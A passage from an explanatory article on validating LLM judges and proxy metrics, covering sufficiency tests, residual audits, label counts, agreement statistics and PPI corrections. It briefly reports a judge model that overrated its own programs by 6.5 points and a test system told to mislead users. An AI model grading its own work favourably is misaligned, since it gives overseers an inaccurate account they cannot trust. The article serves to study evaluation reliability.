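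Testing becomes possible again if the evaluator rules out implausible cases, such as solve rates that depend on the twentieth decimal of the score, for example by assuming that f changes smoothly with the score. The theorem also doesn't apply to a proxy with only a few values, such as a verdict, because the evaluator can compare the arms at each value separately. Shah and Peters mention another exception, where the distribution of one variable given the third is known. Randomising the arms does not provide this distribution, because it fixes the probability of each arm before the proxy exists, and the test requires the probability of each arm given the proxy value.

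Their own proposal is to predict the outcome from the score, predict the arm from the score, and check whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The test is valid if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of cases n grows, which ordinary regression methods can achieve when the true relations are reasonably smooth. For two arms, the covariance being tested is

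$$E\big[\,\rho(S)\,(1-\rho(S))\,\{\mu(S,1)-\mu(S,0)\}\,\big].$$

This is Athey and colleagues' bias formula without its constant denominator. When applied to pooled labels, the test therefore detects the failures that would bias the estimated difference between the arms but misses failures that cancel out across scores.

The table lists the consequences with the data each one needs. Anything that refutes mean sufficiency also refutes full sufficiency.

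| Consequence | Data needed | What a failure refutes |
|---|---|---|
| At each value of S and X, outcomes have the same distribution in every arm | Arm, S, X and Y for the same cases | Full sufficiency; also mean sufficiency if the averages differ |
| The arm adds nothing to a prediction of the average outcome from S and X | Arm, S, X and Y for the same cases | Mean sufficiency, if the prediction has the right shape |
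| Residuals average zero in each arm | Paired labels in each arm, or an f learned elsewhere plus the arm's totals | Mean transport for that arm; also mean sufficiency, if f is correct for the other arms |
| Residuals average zero over all arms pooled | Paired labels | Nothing, because it holds by construction |
| Average outcomes differ between arms by no more than the range of f times V | Shares of each proxy value and average outcome in two arms | Mean sufficiency, or the assumed range of f |
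| Every arm's average outcome lies within the range of f | Average outcome in each arm and a known range | Mean sufficiency, or the assumed range of f |
| One f between 0 and 1 fits every arm's average | Shares of each proxy value and average outcome in two or more arms | Mean sufficiency |
| An arm with a higher pass rate solves at least as many problems | Pass rate and average outcome in two arms | Mean sufficiency, or the assumption that passing never makes success less likely |
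| Cases with a given proxy value and outcome increase by no more than the number that moved to that value | Arm, S and Y for the same cases, with randomised arms | Full mediation, or the assumption about who moved; not sufficiency |
| None, apart from overlap in S and X | Arm and S in one dataset, S and Y in another | Nothing about sufficiency |

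## Audits that label a sample of cases

If a proxy is sufficient and its calibration function is correct, the residuals average zero in every arm. An evaluator can check this for an arm by obtaining the true outcomes for a sample of its cases and comparing them with the predictions. Landesberg and Narayan call this check a transport audit. They recommend auditing each new system before reporting its level of performance or making a high-stakes decision about it.

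### The residual audit

Suppose the company with the AI assistant wants to audit its new version using the calibration function from the old one (0.80 for passed answers and 0.30 for failed ones). It has to choose at random which of the new version's answers to follow up. Suppose it instead emails a survey to every user, and users who solved their problem are twice as likely to reply as users who did not. Among the users who reply, 79% of passed answers and 46% of failed answers solve the problem, so the mean residual is +3 points. The true mean residual is −10.5 points, so the company would miss the flaw.

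Slow outcomes cause a similar problem. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, considers online experiments in which people enrol over several weeks, so early results cover only the first people to enrol. These people are a random sample only if the mix of users and their behaviour stay the same throughout the experiment.

Random selection does not have to give every case the same chance. The company could label every failed answer and one in five passed answers, as long as it weights each residual by the inverse of that case's chance of selection. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, estimate an arm's average outcome this way:

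$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,f(S_i,X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,\{Y_i - f(S_i,X_i)\}\right]$$

Here R is 1 for a labelled case and 0 otherwise, and φ is the case's chance of getting a label. The first term is the proxy's prediction, and the second is the weighted residual. The estimate is unbiased even if f is wrong, so the labels that reveal a bias can also be used to correct for it. In a partly simulated benchmark of four AI agents, the estimate's bias stayed below 0.003 for every agent. Ameur and colleagues also show that it is best to label cases in proportion to how much the outcome varies at each proxy value. In their simulation, though, labelling uniformly gave a variance only about 8% above the ideal.

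Next, the company needs to fit f on cases outside the audit. A function fitted to the audited cases will match their outcomes too closely, which makes the residuals too small. If labels are scarce, the company can divide the labeled cases into five parts, fit f on four, compute residuals on the fifth, and repeat until every case has a residual. The labels used to fit f should also come only from the old version, because if f is fitted to both versions, the residuals will understate the new version's error.

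The company then averages the residuals and computes a standard error, which has two parts:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n} + \text{Var}(\bar{f})$$

The first part depends on the standard deviation of the residuals (σ_r) and the number of audit labels (n). The second is the uncertainty in the arm's average prediction, which arises because f is itself an estimate. With 160 audit labels, the first part alone gives a standard error of 3.8 points. If f came from only 200 labels on the old version, the full standard error is 4.8 points. A test with a nominal 5% error rate would reject a good judge about 15% of the time if it ignored the second part. Landesberg and Narayan estimate the second part by refitting f several times, leaving out a different portion of its labels each time, and measuring how much the results change.

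The standard error also has to allow for cases that resemble each other. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 programming tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. When they treated the tasks as independent, they wrongly declared at least one system better than another in 18.8% of runs. Treating each project as a unit reduced this to 3.5%.

An evaluator who audits several arms has several chances of a false alarm. If four arms are all sound and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of arms, so the evaluator would test each of the four at the 1.25% level.

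Looking at the results repeatedly has a similar effect. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases and recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every case. The interval contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. They propose using a confidence sequence instead, which gives wider intervals that are valid across all looks together. It contained the true value at every look in 99.5% of the audits.

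If an arm fails the audit, Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting levels from the proxy for that arm. The evaluator can instead collect enough labels from the arm to fit a new f, or rely on labels alone. Adding the mean residual to the prediction also corrects the average, but they do not recommend it as the default because it leaves errors at particular scores.

An arm can also pass because its errors at different scores cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that the average size of a judge's calibration errors is at least as large as the mean residual, but can be much larger. In the version where 74% of passed answers and 44% of failed ones succeed, the mean residual is zero, but the residuals average −6 points for passed answers and +14 points for failed ones.

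These checks need more labels, because each band of scores contains only part of the sample. With a correction for testing two bands, the company needs about 120 failed answers, and so about 400 labels overall, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 14-point error. If an audit of 200 labels used the ten bands that Landesberg and Narayan suggest, each band would have 20 labels and, for a yes-or-no outcome, a standard error of about ten points.

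### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose f is known exactly and the company tests one arm at the 5% level. It rejects if the mean residual is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of rejecting, the true bias b must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The number of labels needed is therefore

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_r^2}{b^2}.$$

The residual variance for the new version is 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.35 for the passed answers, plus 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.70 for the failed ones, plus 0.005 because the two groups have different mean residuals. The total is 0.227, so σ_r is 0.476. The company needs about 160 labels to detect the bias of −0.105. It would need about 3,700 if passed answers fell short by less, so that the overall bias was −0.02.

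| True bias | Yes-or-no outcome, one arm | Yes-or-no outcome, four arms (labels in each) | Graded outcome with σ_r = 0.15, one arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.105 | 160 | 230 | under 20 |
| −0.05 | 640 | 900 | 70 |
| −0.02 | 3,700 | 5,200 | 440 |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. The company would detect the assistant's flaw only about a third of the time with 50 labels, and 88% of the time with 200. But a bias of −5 points is enough to cancel the predicted gain, and even with 200 labels the company would detect a bias of that size only about 35% of the time.

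The recommendation makes more sense for graded outcomes. The number of labels needed is proportional to the square of the residuals' spread, so reducing the spread to a third reduces the labels to a ninth. If the outcome is a quality score between 0 and 1 and most predictions are within 0.15 of it, 200 labels are usually enough to detect a bias of three points. A yes-or-no outcome can't be that close to its prediction unless the prediction is near 0 or 1. For example, an answer with an 80% chance of success has a residual of either +0.20 or −0.80. A better judge reduces the number of labels needed because it moves the predictions towards 0 or 1. If 95% of passed answers and 5% of failed ones solved the problem, the company could detect a two-point bias with about 930 labels.

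The figures in the table are also minimums, since they assume that f is exact. If f is estimated from 200 labels on the old version, the chance that 160 audit labels reveal the assistant's flaw falls from 80% to 59%. For a bias of two points, an f estimated from 1,000 labels is so uncertain that no number of audit labels would give an 80% chance of detection. The company would need about 7,000 labels for the calibration and another 7,000 for the audit. An A/B test that used those labels to measure outcomes directly in both versions would have similar precision, so when the bias is this small, the company could run that comparison instead and would gain little from testing whether its judge is sufficient.

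Rare outcomes can also make the standard error unreliable. Chen took samples of 30,000 users from a large Criteo advertising experiment in which few users bought anything. In these samples, 95% intervals from a label-corrected estimate contained the true value only 85% of the time.

### Showing that the bias is small

Suppose the company audits 100 answers and finds a mean residual of −3 points with a standard error of 4.4. The difference from zero is not significant, so the judge passes. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −10 to +4 points. Because the company predicted a gain of five points, the data are compatible with both a real improvement and a loss. The judge would have been even more likely to pass a smaller audit, so a company could get any judge approved by collecting few enough labels.

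An equivalence test assumes that the proxy's bias is larger than the company can tolerate unless the data show otherwise. The company chooses the largest bias it could tolerate, called the margin, before it sees the data. It trusts the proxy only if the data reject a bias larger than the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this means that the 90% confidence interval for the bias must lie entirely within the margin. The audit of 100 answers fails this test with a margin of five points.

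The five-point margin is the size of the predicted gain. If the judge is unbiased, the company needs about 600 labels for an 80% chance of passing, or about 3,700 with a two-point margin. It needs about 430 if it only wants to rule out a bias below −5, since a judge that underrates the new version would not lead it to launch a harmful one. Equivalence tests also avoid rejecting a judge for a negligible bias. With 50,000 labels, a bias of half a point would be significantly different from zero but well within either margin.

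Chen shows that a proxy can pass an audit and still give a substantially biased estimate. The audit compares two estimates of a treatment's effect, one based on the proxy alone and one corrected with labels, and raises a warning if they differ by more than chance would explain. In an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, early signals such as website visits stood in for purchases. The proxy-only estimate had a bias of about 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 7.2% of the time. But the warning appeared in only 11% of the random splits into labelled and unlabelled customers.

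In the Criteo experiment, with about 14 million users, the same comparison did detect the same kind of violation. In simulations at two sample sizes, the warning detected smaller violations with the larger sample, but the proxy's intervals were also narrower, so smaller violations were enough to make them unreliable. More data therefore shifts the range of harmful but undetected violations toward smaller ones without eliminating it. Chen recommends the label-corrected estimate for the main analysis and the proxy-only estimate as a secondary check.

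A test can err in the opposite direction if it requires near-certainty to reject. Afrin and Shihab studied 13 judges that give a probability that an answer is correct, to test whether a calibration function learned on one kind of task still works on another. Their test reports a failure only when the labels show with near-certainty that the calibration error exceeds a chosen tolerance. Because the test makes no assumptions about the spread of the data, its safety margins are wide, totaling about 30 percentage points with 1,024 labels from each kind of task. At that size the test had a power of only 0.13, and Afrin and Shihab warn against treating a failure to reject as approval.

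The labels were more useful for recalibrating the judge. Adjusting the judge's probabilities with 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, while reusing an adjustment function from another task did harm in 34%.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan tested their audit on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Five systems answered every prompt. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary instruction to be helpful. A clone used the same model and instruction with a different random seed, and a premium system used the larger Llama 3.1 405B. A fourth system was told to imagine parallel universes and choose the reply that would most improve the user's life, and a fifth was told to confuse and mislead the user.

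The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that scored each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, scored the same answers with the same instructions, and its scores served as the outcome. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the calibration function on the base system and audited each of the other four at a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. The clone, the premium system and the parallel-universe system passed. The deliberately unhelpful system failed, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. After correction, its average score was about 0.48, compared with around 0.75 for the others.

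The audit clearly detects gross failures, but a bias of 0.31 is so large that about 30 labels would usually be enough to reveal it, even with residuals as spread out as those of a yes-or-no outcome. None of the systems had a known bias of two or five points, so the experiment does not measure how often the audit would miss a bias of that size. The three passes also came from ordinary significance tests, not equivalence tests.

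In the same experiment, the judge's raw scores gave the wrong level for the outcome, though they put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order. When Landesberg and Narayan treated the judge's average score as the outcome, their 95% intervals missed the true value in all 50 repeated runs. More data would only have narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

Calibration reduced the typical error by 72%, from 0.083 to 0.023. But intervals that ignored uncertainty in f contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the number of prompts and labels. With labels on 5% of 1,000 prompts, about 90% of the variance came from uncertainty in f. Coverage reached about 95% once the method added a residual correction and refitted f in repeated resamples of the data. These figures leave out the unhelpful system, so they show how well the intervals work when the calibration carries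 over.

With labels on 5% of about 5,000 prompts, the method put 99% of pairs in the right order for $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything. The $4.05 does not include the audits. At the same price per label, 200 audit labels for each of the four other systems would add $1.76.

The outcome in this experiment was another model's score, so the study does not test the judge against users' experience. If GPT-5 and the small judge both overrate long or flattering answers, their scores will agree and the residuals will average zero, even if the answers don't help users. Landesberg and Narayan explicitly assume that the outcome they use matches what people would want after careful thought, and they leave this assumption outside their statistical framework.

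A second experiment used a real outcome, whether programs written for 257 short coding problems passed automatic tests. GPT-4o mini, the judge, estimated each program's chance of passing. The calibration function came from programs that GPT-4o wrote with a standard instruction, 87.4% of which passed the tests. Versions of GPT-4o with expert and minimal instructions passed the audit. A deliberately buggy version failed the audit, with a mean residual of −0.280. GPT-4o mini's own programs also failed it, with a mean residual of −0.065 (p = 0.006), so the model overrated its own code by 6.5 percentage points on average.

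Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to a model's preference for its own work and warn against letting any model judge itself without an audit. But something simpler may explain the pass rates. GPT-4o mini's programs passed 80.9% of the time, so the calibrated judge must have predicted about 87.4%, the same rate as for GPT-4o. A judge that could not tell working code from broken code would predict that rate for every system. This judge could barely tell them apart. When Landesberg and Narayan turned its scores into verdicts, it passed working programs only about five percentage points more often than broken ones. To separate the two explanations, they would need a different judge to score the same programs.

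The p-value also implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the standard error was similar for the two versions that passed, the audit would usually have missed a bias of three points in either.

### Headline experiments

Persson and colleagues used real human behaviour as the outcome. Between 2013 and 2015, the news site Upworthy ran thousands of experiments in which it showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted their clicks. Persson and colleagues selected 417 experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not. They asked GPT-4o mini to predict each headline's click rate, and averaged ten predictions to reduce random variation. To check whether the model had memorised the headlines, they gave it the first four words of 300 of them and asked it to write the rest, and it reproduced almost none.

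Question headlines reduced the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model's raw predictions implied a reduction of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. Persson and colleagues then calibrated the predictions against clicks using linear regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The last two methods combine many decision trees and can fit curved relationships.

| Estimate | Effect on click rate (percentage points) | Share of human effect | Gap from human effect (standard errors) |
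|---|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.116 | 100% | – |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

The two flexible methods come within sampling error of the human effect, but the best estimate is only two-thirds of it. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a blog post about the study, overstates this result by describing it as recovering the effect. The 90% interval for the random forest's gap includes a shortfall of about three-quarters of the effect, so the result would fail an equivalence test with a margin of half the effect. The difference between linear and flexible calibration is also smaller than the standard error of the human effect, so the data don't clearly show that the flexible methods estimate effects better.

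Persson and colleagues also ran a residual test. They fitted each calibration function on the earliest 80% of the experiments and averaged its residuals over the latest 20%. Linear calibration failed the test because actual click rates averaged 0.20 percentage points higher than it predicted, a difference 3.8 standard errors from zero. The mean residual was 1.6 standard errors from zero for the random forest and 1.4 for the gradient-boosted trees.

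This test measures stability over time more than sufficiency, because it pools question headlines and other headlines in equal numbers, so opposite errors in the two arms cancel. The fitted function already matches the average click rate in the early experiments, so a large pooled residual in the late ones means that click rates changed or that the function extrapolates badly. Linear calibration may have failed because it extrapolated badly. Calendar week was one of its inputs, and a straight line extends any past trend indefinitely, while tree-based methods level off at the edge of their data.

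The last column of the table is the relevant one for sufficiency, because its gap reflects the difference between the two arms' mean residuals. By this measure, the evidence against linear calibration is 2.3 standard errors, not 3.8. Even this gap may arise because a straight line fits poorly rather than because the proxy fails.

Spotify calls Upworthy a near-ideal test case because the treatments are short, similar texts and language models learn from large amounts of writing about what makes headlines attractive. The effects of a new page layout or price would be harder to predict.

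Persson and colleagues used simulations to study failures whose size they could control. When sufficiency and comparability both held, the true effect was 0.30. The raw proxy gave 0.75, and the calibrated estimate was within about 0.001 of the true value. They then added an effect on the outcome that bypassed the proxy. The calibrated estimate missed only about 40% of the added effect, because the calibration function was fitted on both arms and absorbed the rest. In another simulation, the outcome depended on the model's average response, and single responses were very noisy. The true effect was again 0.30. Using one response per case gave an estimate of 0.02, and averaging 200 responses raised it to 0.28.

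In their last simulation, Persson and colleagues learned the calibration function from two old treatments that satisfied sufficiency and applied it to a new one. The new treatment also affected the outcome in a way that bypassed the proxy, so their estimate was 0.14 below the true effect of 0.72. They could not have detected this error from the data on the old treatments.

The logic supports the point better than the numbers do. Even for the old treatments, where the assumption held, the estimate was 0.12 too high, and the true effect was only 0.30. The error was about as large where the assumption failed, but it was a smaller share of the true effect.

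The remedy is to collect some outcomes under the new treatment, and Persson and colleagues propose choosing the size of this pilot by weighing its cost against the cost of a mistake. If n people take part at a cost of c each, the treatment will reach N users, and a wrong decision costs ℓ per user, the expected loss is

$$L(n) = n\,c + N\,\ell\;P\big(\,|\hat{\tau}(n)-\tau| > \kappa\,\big).$$

Here τ is the true effect, τ̂(n) is an estimate that combines the proxy with the pilot, and κ is the largest error that would not matter, like the margin in an equivalence test. The best pilot is larger when mistakes have serious consequences and when the new treatment is unlike the old ones. For a low-stakes change that closely resembles earlier ones, it may be best to run no pilot.

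## Studies of agreement between judges and people

Agreement studies are the most common evidence for a judge, and they cost much less than a pilot with users. Researchers have people and the judge rate the same sample of outputs, then report how well the ratings match, often as a single number covering outputs from several systems.

### What agreement measures

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and people give the same rating. Suppose raters could tell exactly which of the assistant's answers solved the problem. Of every 1,000 answers from the old version, the judge passes 480 that solve it and fails 280 that do not, so agreement is 76%. Some of this would happen by chance, since a judge that passed 60% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the excess agreement by the largest possible excess:

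$$\kappa = \frac{0.76 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.50$$

Krippendorff's alpha does the same for several raters and for ordered scales. For numerical scores, researchers usually report a correlation.

None of these figures shows whether the judge's errors favour one version. Suppose the old version solves 60% of problems, and out of every 1,000 answers the judge wrongly fails 100 and makes no other errors. The new version solves 55%, and the judge's only errors are 100 bad answers passed out of every 1,000 answers. Agreement is 90% and kappa is about 0.8 for both versions, yet the pass rate rises from 50% to 65% while the share of solved problems falls by five points. Calibrating the judge on the old version does not help, because the calibrated estimate is that the new version solves 72% of problems.

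Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with agreement r can overstate or understate a system's success rate by as much as 1 − r. The estimated difference between two systems can therefore be wrong by up to twice that amount. GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversations. Without further assumptions, this level of agreement guarantees the correct order only for systems that differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by one or two points, and guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%.

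A judge can even reverse a ranking if it is less accurate than the models it grades. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two models answer 85% and 95% correctly, including every question the judge gets right. If the judge's answers are the answer key, the weaker model scores 95% because it makes most of the same mistakes as the judge, and the stronger one scores 85%. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly, but using its answers as the key substantially reordered the ten best models.

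Low agreement does not rule out sufficiency either. If passed answers solved 55% of problems and failed ones 45% in every version, the verdict would be sufficient even though it agreed with the outcome only 55% of the time.

### Errors that differ between versions

To find errors that favour one version, an evaluator has to measure two error rates in each version. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a fraction p of a version's answers are good, its pass rate is

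$$\text{Se}\,p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p) = (1-\text{Sp}) + (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\,p.$$

When the judge has the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) on both versions, the constant term cancels, and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. This multiplier, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. As long as J is positive, equal errors can shrink an effect but cannot reverse it.

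Schultzberg extends this to unequal errors. Write p₀ and p₁ for the shares of good answers in the old and new versions, J₀ for Youden's J on the old version, and Δ for a change from old to new. The difference in pass rates is

$$J_0\,(p_1-p_0) + \Delta\text{Se}\;p_1 - \Delta\text{Sp}\;(1-p_1).$$

In Schultzberg's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on the old version, so J₀ is 0.85. The new version raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, the pass rate would rise by 0.85 × 2.0, or 1.7 points. But the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, which lowers the pass rate by 0.03 × 65, or 1.95 points. The pass rate therefore falls by 0.25 points even though the share of good answers rose by 2.0 points.

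An agreement study would probably not reveal the problem, because agreement falls only from 92% for the old version to 90% for the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the three-point drop in sensitivity, the evaluator would need about 1,800 good answers from each version, which would require about 2,800 labels per version.

In the company's case, the main problem is the judge's specificity. The judge fails 70% of the old version's bad answers but only 46% of the new version's. If its error rates had been the same for both versions, the pass rate would have fallen by 2.75 points. Instead it rose by ten, because the lower specificity added 10.9 points and a slightly higher sensitivity added 1.9.

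Real judges' error rates also seem to depend on which models' answers they compare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses human votes from Chatbot Arena on contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with people 74% of the time when they preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude, but only 44% of the time when they preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude. Each figure comes from about 25 votes, so the difference is only a little over two standard errors.

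### Comparing a judge with a human annotator

A figure for agreement between a judge and people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore tests whether a model matches a group of annotators about as well as the group's own members do.

To decide whether to approve a model as a judge, Calderon and colleagues have at least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items. They set one person aside and check, for each item, whether that person's rating or the model's is closer to the others' ratings, counting a tie for both. They then compare the share of items on which the model was at least as close with the same share for the person. The model beats the person if the data show that its share is higher, or lower by less than a margin that reflects the model's lower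 cost. The margin is 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowd workers. They repeat the comparison for each person, correct for multiple tests, and approve the model if it beats at least half of the group.

The study covered six models and ten datasets. With plain instructions, 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed, but none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Two models passed on SummEval when the prompt included four rated examples. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on features of colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

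The test requires the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement. They repeatedly draw a few human ratings for each item, replace one with the model's, and measure how Krippendorff's alpha changes. The model passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by no more than a set amount, 10% by default. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, 11 of which did not meet the older test's requirements. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompt.

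Passing either test shows that a model is a reasonable substitute for a typical annotator, but not that its errors are the same in every arm. Suppose a judge matches a typical expert except that it also passes bad answers that make up 10% of the new version's output. This lowers its standing against each expert by at most ten points, which is within the 20-point margin, so it would pass with enough items. Yet it would overstate the new version's success rate by ten points. The tests also can't detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators, such as a preference for long answers.

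### Items with more than one defensible rating

Agreement can also mislead when several ratings of an item are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, give the example of toxicity, where a comment may be offensive on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Most studies make raters choose a single answer. A person and a judge who both consider "toxic" and "not toxic" acceptable may choose differently, which the study will count as disagreement. They may also choose the same answer while differing about which others are acceptable.

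The distinction matters to someone who wants to remove every comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading. Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters pick only one option, we cannot tell which ratings they find acceptable unless the instructions say how to handle items with more than one reasonable reading. For a yes-or-no question, an unambiguous "maybe" option would be enough to tell.

Researchers tested nine language models on 11 rating tasks. They selected judges by different measures of agreement, then checked how well those judges filtered outputs or estimated how common a property was. Judges selected by agreement on single choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by agreement on all acceptable ratings. In an earlier version of the experiments, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for toxicity on single choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When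 the researchers considered all acceptable ratings, Mistral Small was the best of the eight.

The datasets contained only people's single choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose one rating would also have accepted another. They varied this assumption over the range they had measured in the language models. The experiments therefore show how large the problem could be, but not how large it is among human raters. They suggest measuring this by asking people, for a small sample of items, for both their single choice and all the ratings they would accept. In their simulations, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as well as complete data would.

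Ambiguous items can also bias a comparison between versions. Suppose 10% of the old version's answers and 20% of the new version's are ambiguous, and the judge passes all of them while people reject them all. If the judge and people agree about every other answer, the judge will overstate the new version's gain by ten percentage points.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Some evaluators ask a judge which of two answers is better instead of having it score each one. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) argues that judges are more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them, based on 480 answers from a public sample of Landesberg and Narayan's data. The small judge gave 61% of the answers a score of exactly 0.85, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with GPT-5's. Sood then paired the answers, and when the small judge's scores for a pair differed, GPT-5 preferred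 the answer with the higher score 73.6% of the time.

This doesn't show that the judge compares better than it scores, because Sood derived the comparisons from the same scores. If scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.39, the judge and GPT-5 would order about 63% of pairs the same way. Sood's figure is 64% when ties count as half right, which is about what the correlation alone would predict.

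Sood also compared 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The judge's scores were tied in 23 pairs and gave the right order in 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 26 pairs included an answer from a system that Landesberg and Narayan had told to be unhelpful. The judge ordered all 18 correctly but only four of the other eight.

Sood cites Liusie and colleagues, who argue that direct comparisons between answers often outperform scoring, but also Jeong and colleagues, who argue that such comparisons can amplify some of a judge's biases. For example, asking a judge that favors long answers to choose between a short answer and a long one does not remove that bias.

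### Correcting the estimate with labels

When the judge's errors differ between versions, labels can still correct the estimate of each version's success rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction, developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, solves the pass-rate equation for the share of good answers:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{RG}} = \frac{\bar{S} + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Here S̄ is the judge's pass rate. The correction assumes that the sensitivity and specificity apply to the version under evaluation. It also needs J, the denominator, to be well above zero. Landesberg and Narayan's judge of computer code had a J of 0.05, so a one-point error in the pass rate would change the estimate by 20 points.

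Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead subtracts the judge's average error on n labelled cases:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{PPI}} = \bar{S} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(S_i - Y_i)$$

It assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the version's own cases. This is the residual correction used in audits, with the raw verdict in place of the calibration function. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight λ:

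$$\hat{y}_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar{S}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{S}_{\text{labelled}})$$

If λ is zero, the estimate uses only the labels. A useless judge therefore need not make the estimate worse.

If the company reuses the old version's error rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula, it gets (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1), or 80%, which is further from the true 54.5% than the 65% it predicted from the calibration function. The formula gives the correct answer with error rates measured on the new version. PPI does too, because it subtracts the 15.5 points by which the new version's pass rate exceeds its solve rate, and 70 − 15.5 is 54.5.

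*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that an evaluator can reuse Rogan-Gladen calibration data for other models if the judge's error rates are the same for each, but PPI++ needs labels for the specific model being evaluated.

When PPI and Rogan-Gladen both have labels from the right model, PPI is more efficient. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance in large samples for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. For yes-or-no outcomes, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. In simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

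They also tested the methods on the Claude contests, using human votes for a random 10% of the comparisons (41 to 49 votes per contest).

| Method | Average width of 90% interval for Claude's win rate |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

In three of the six combinations of judge and contest, intervals based on the judge's uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time, which is the intended rate. PPI++ therefore removed the judges' bias, but there is no sign that the judges made the estimates more precise, since by the usual formula an interval from the votes alone would have been only 0.23 to 0.26 wide.

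Landesberg and Narayan compared Rogan-Gladen with continuous calibration, which uses the judge's full score instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. They used 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, on which the judge's average J was 0.41. Continuous calibration was substantially more precise for the same number of labels. They then changed the share of wins among the labelled pairs while keeping it at about 51% in the test data. This biased continuous calibration but not Rogan-Gladen.

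A calibration function depends on how common good answers are in the labelled data. Suppose the company takes many of its labels from complaints, so that only 30% of the labelled answers solved the problem, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity remain 80% and 70%. In this sample, 53% of the answers the judge passed solved the problem, compared with 11% of those it failed. Applying these rates to the old version's 60% pass rate gives an estimate that it solves 36% of problems, when it actually solves 60%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 60%, because choosing cases by their outcome does not change how often the judge passes good or bad answers. It would fail if people who complain also asked questions on which the judge makes more mistakes.

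### How many labels a judge can save

For yes-or-no outcomes, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimate can use a judge's verdicts more efficiently than PPI++ with the best λ, if it has randomly chosen labels and no other information about the cases. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

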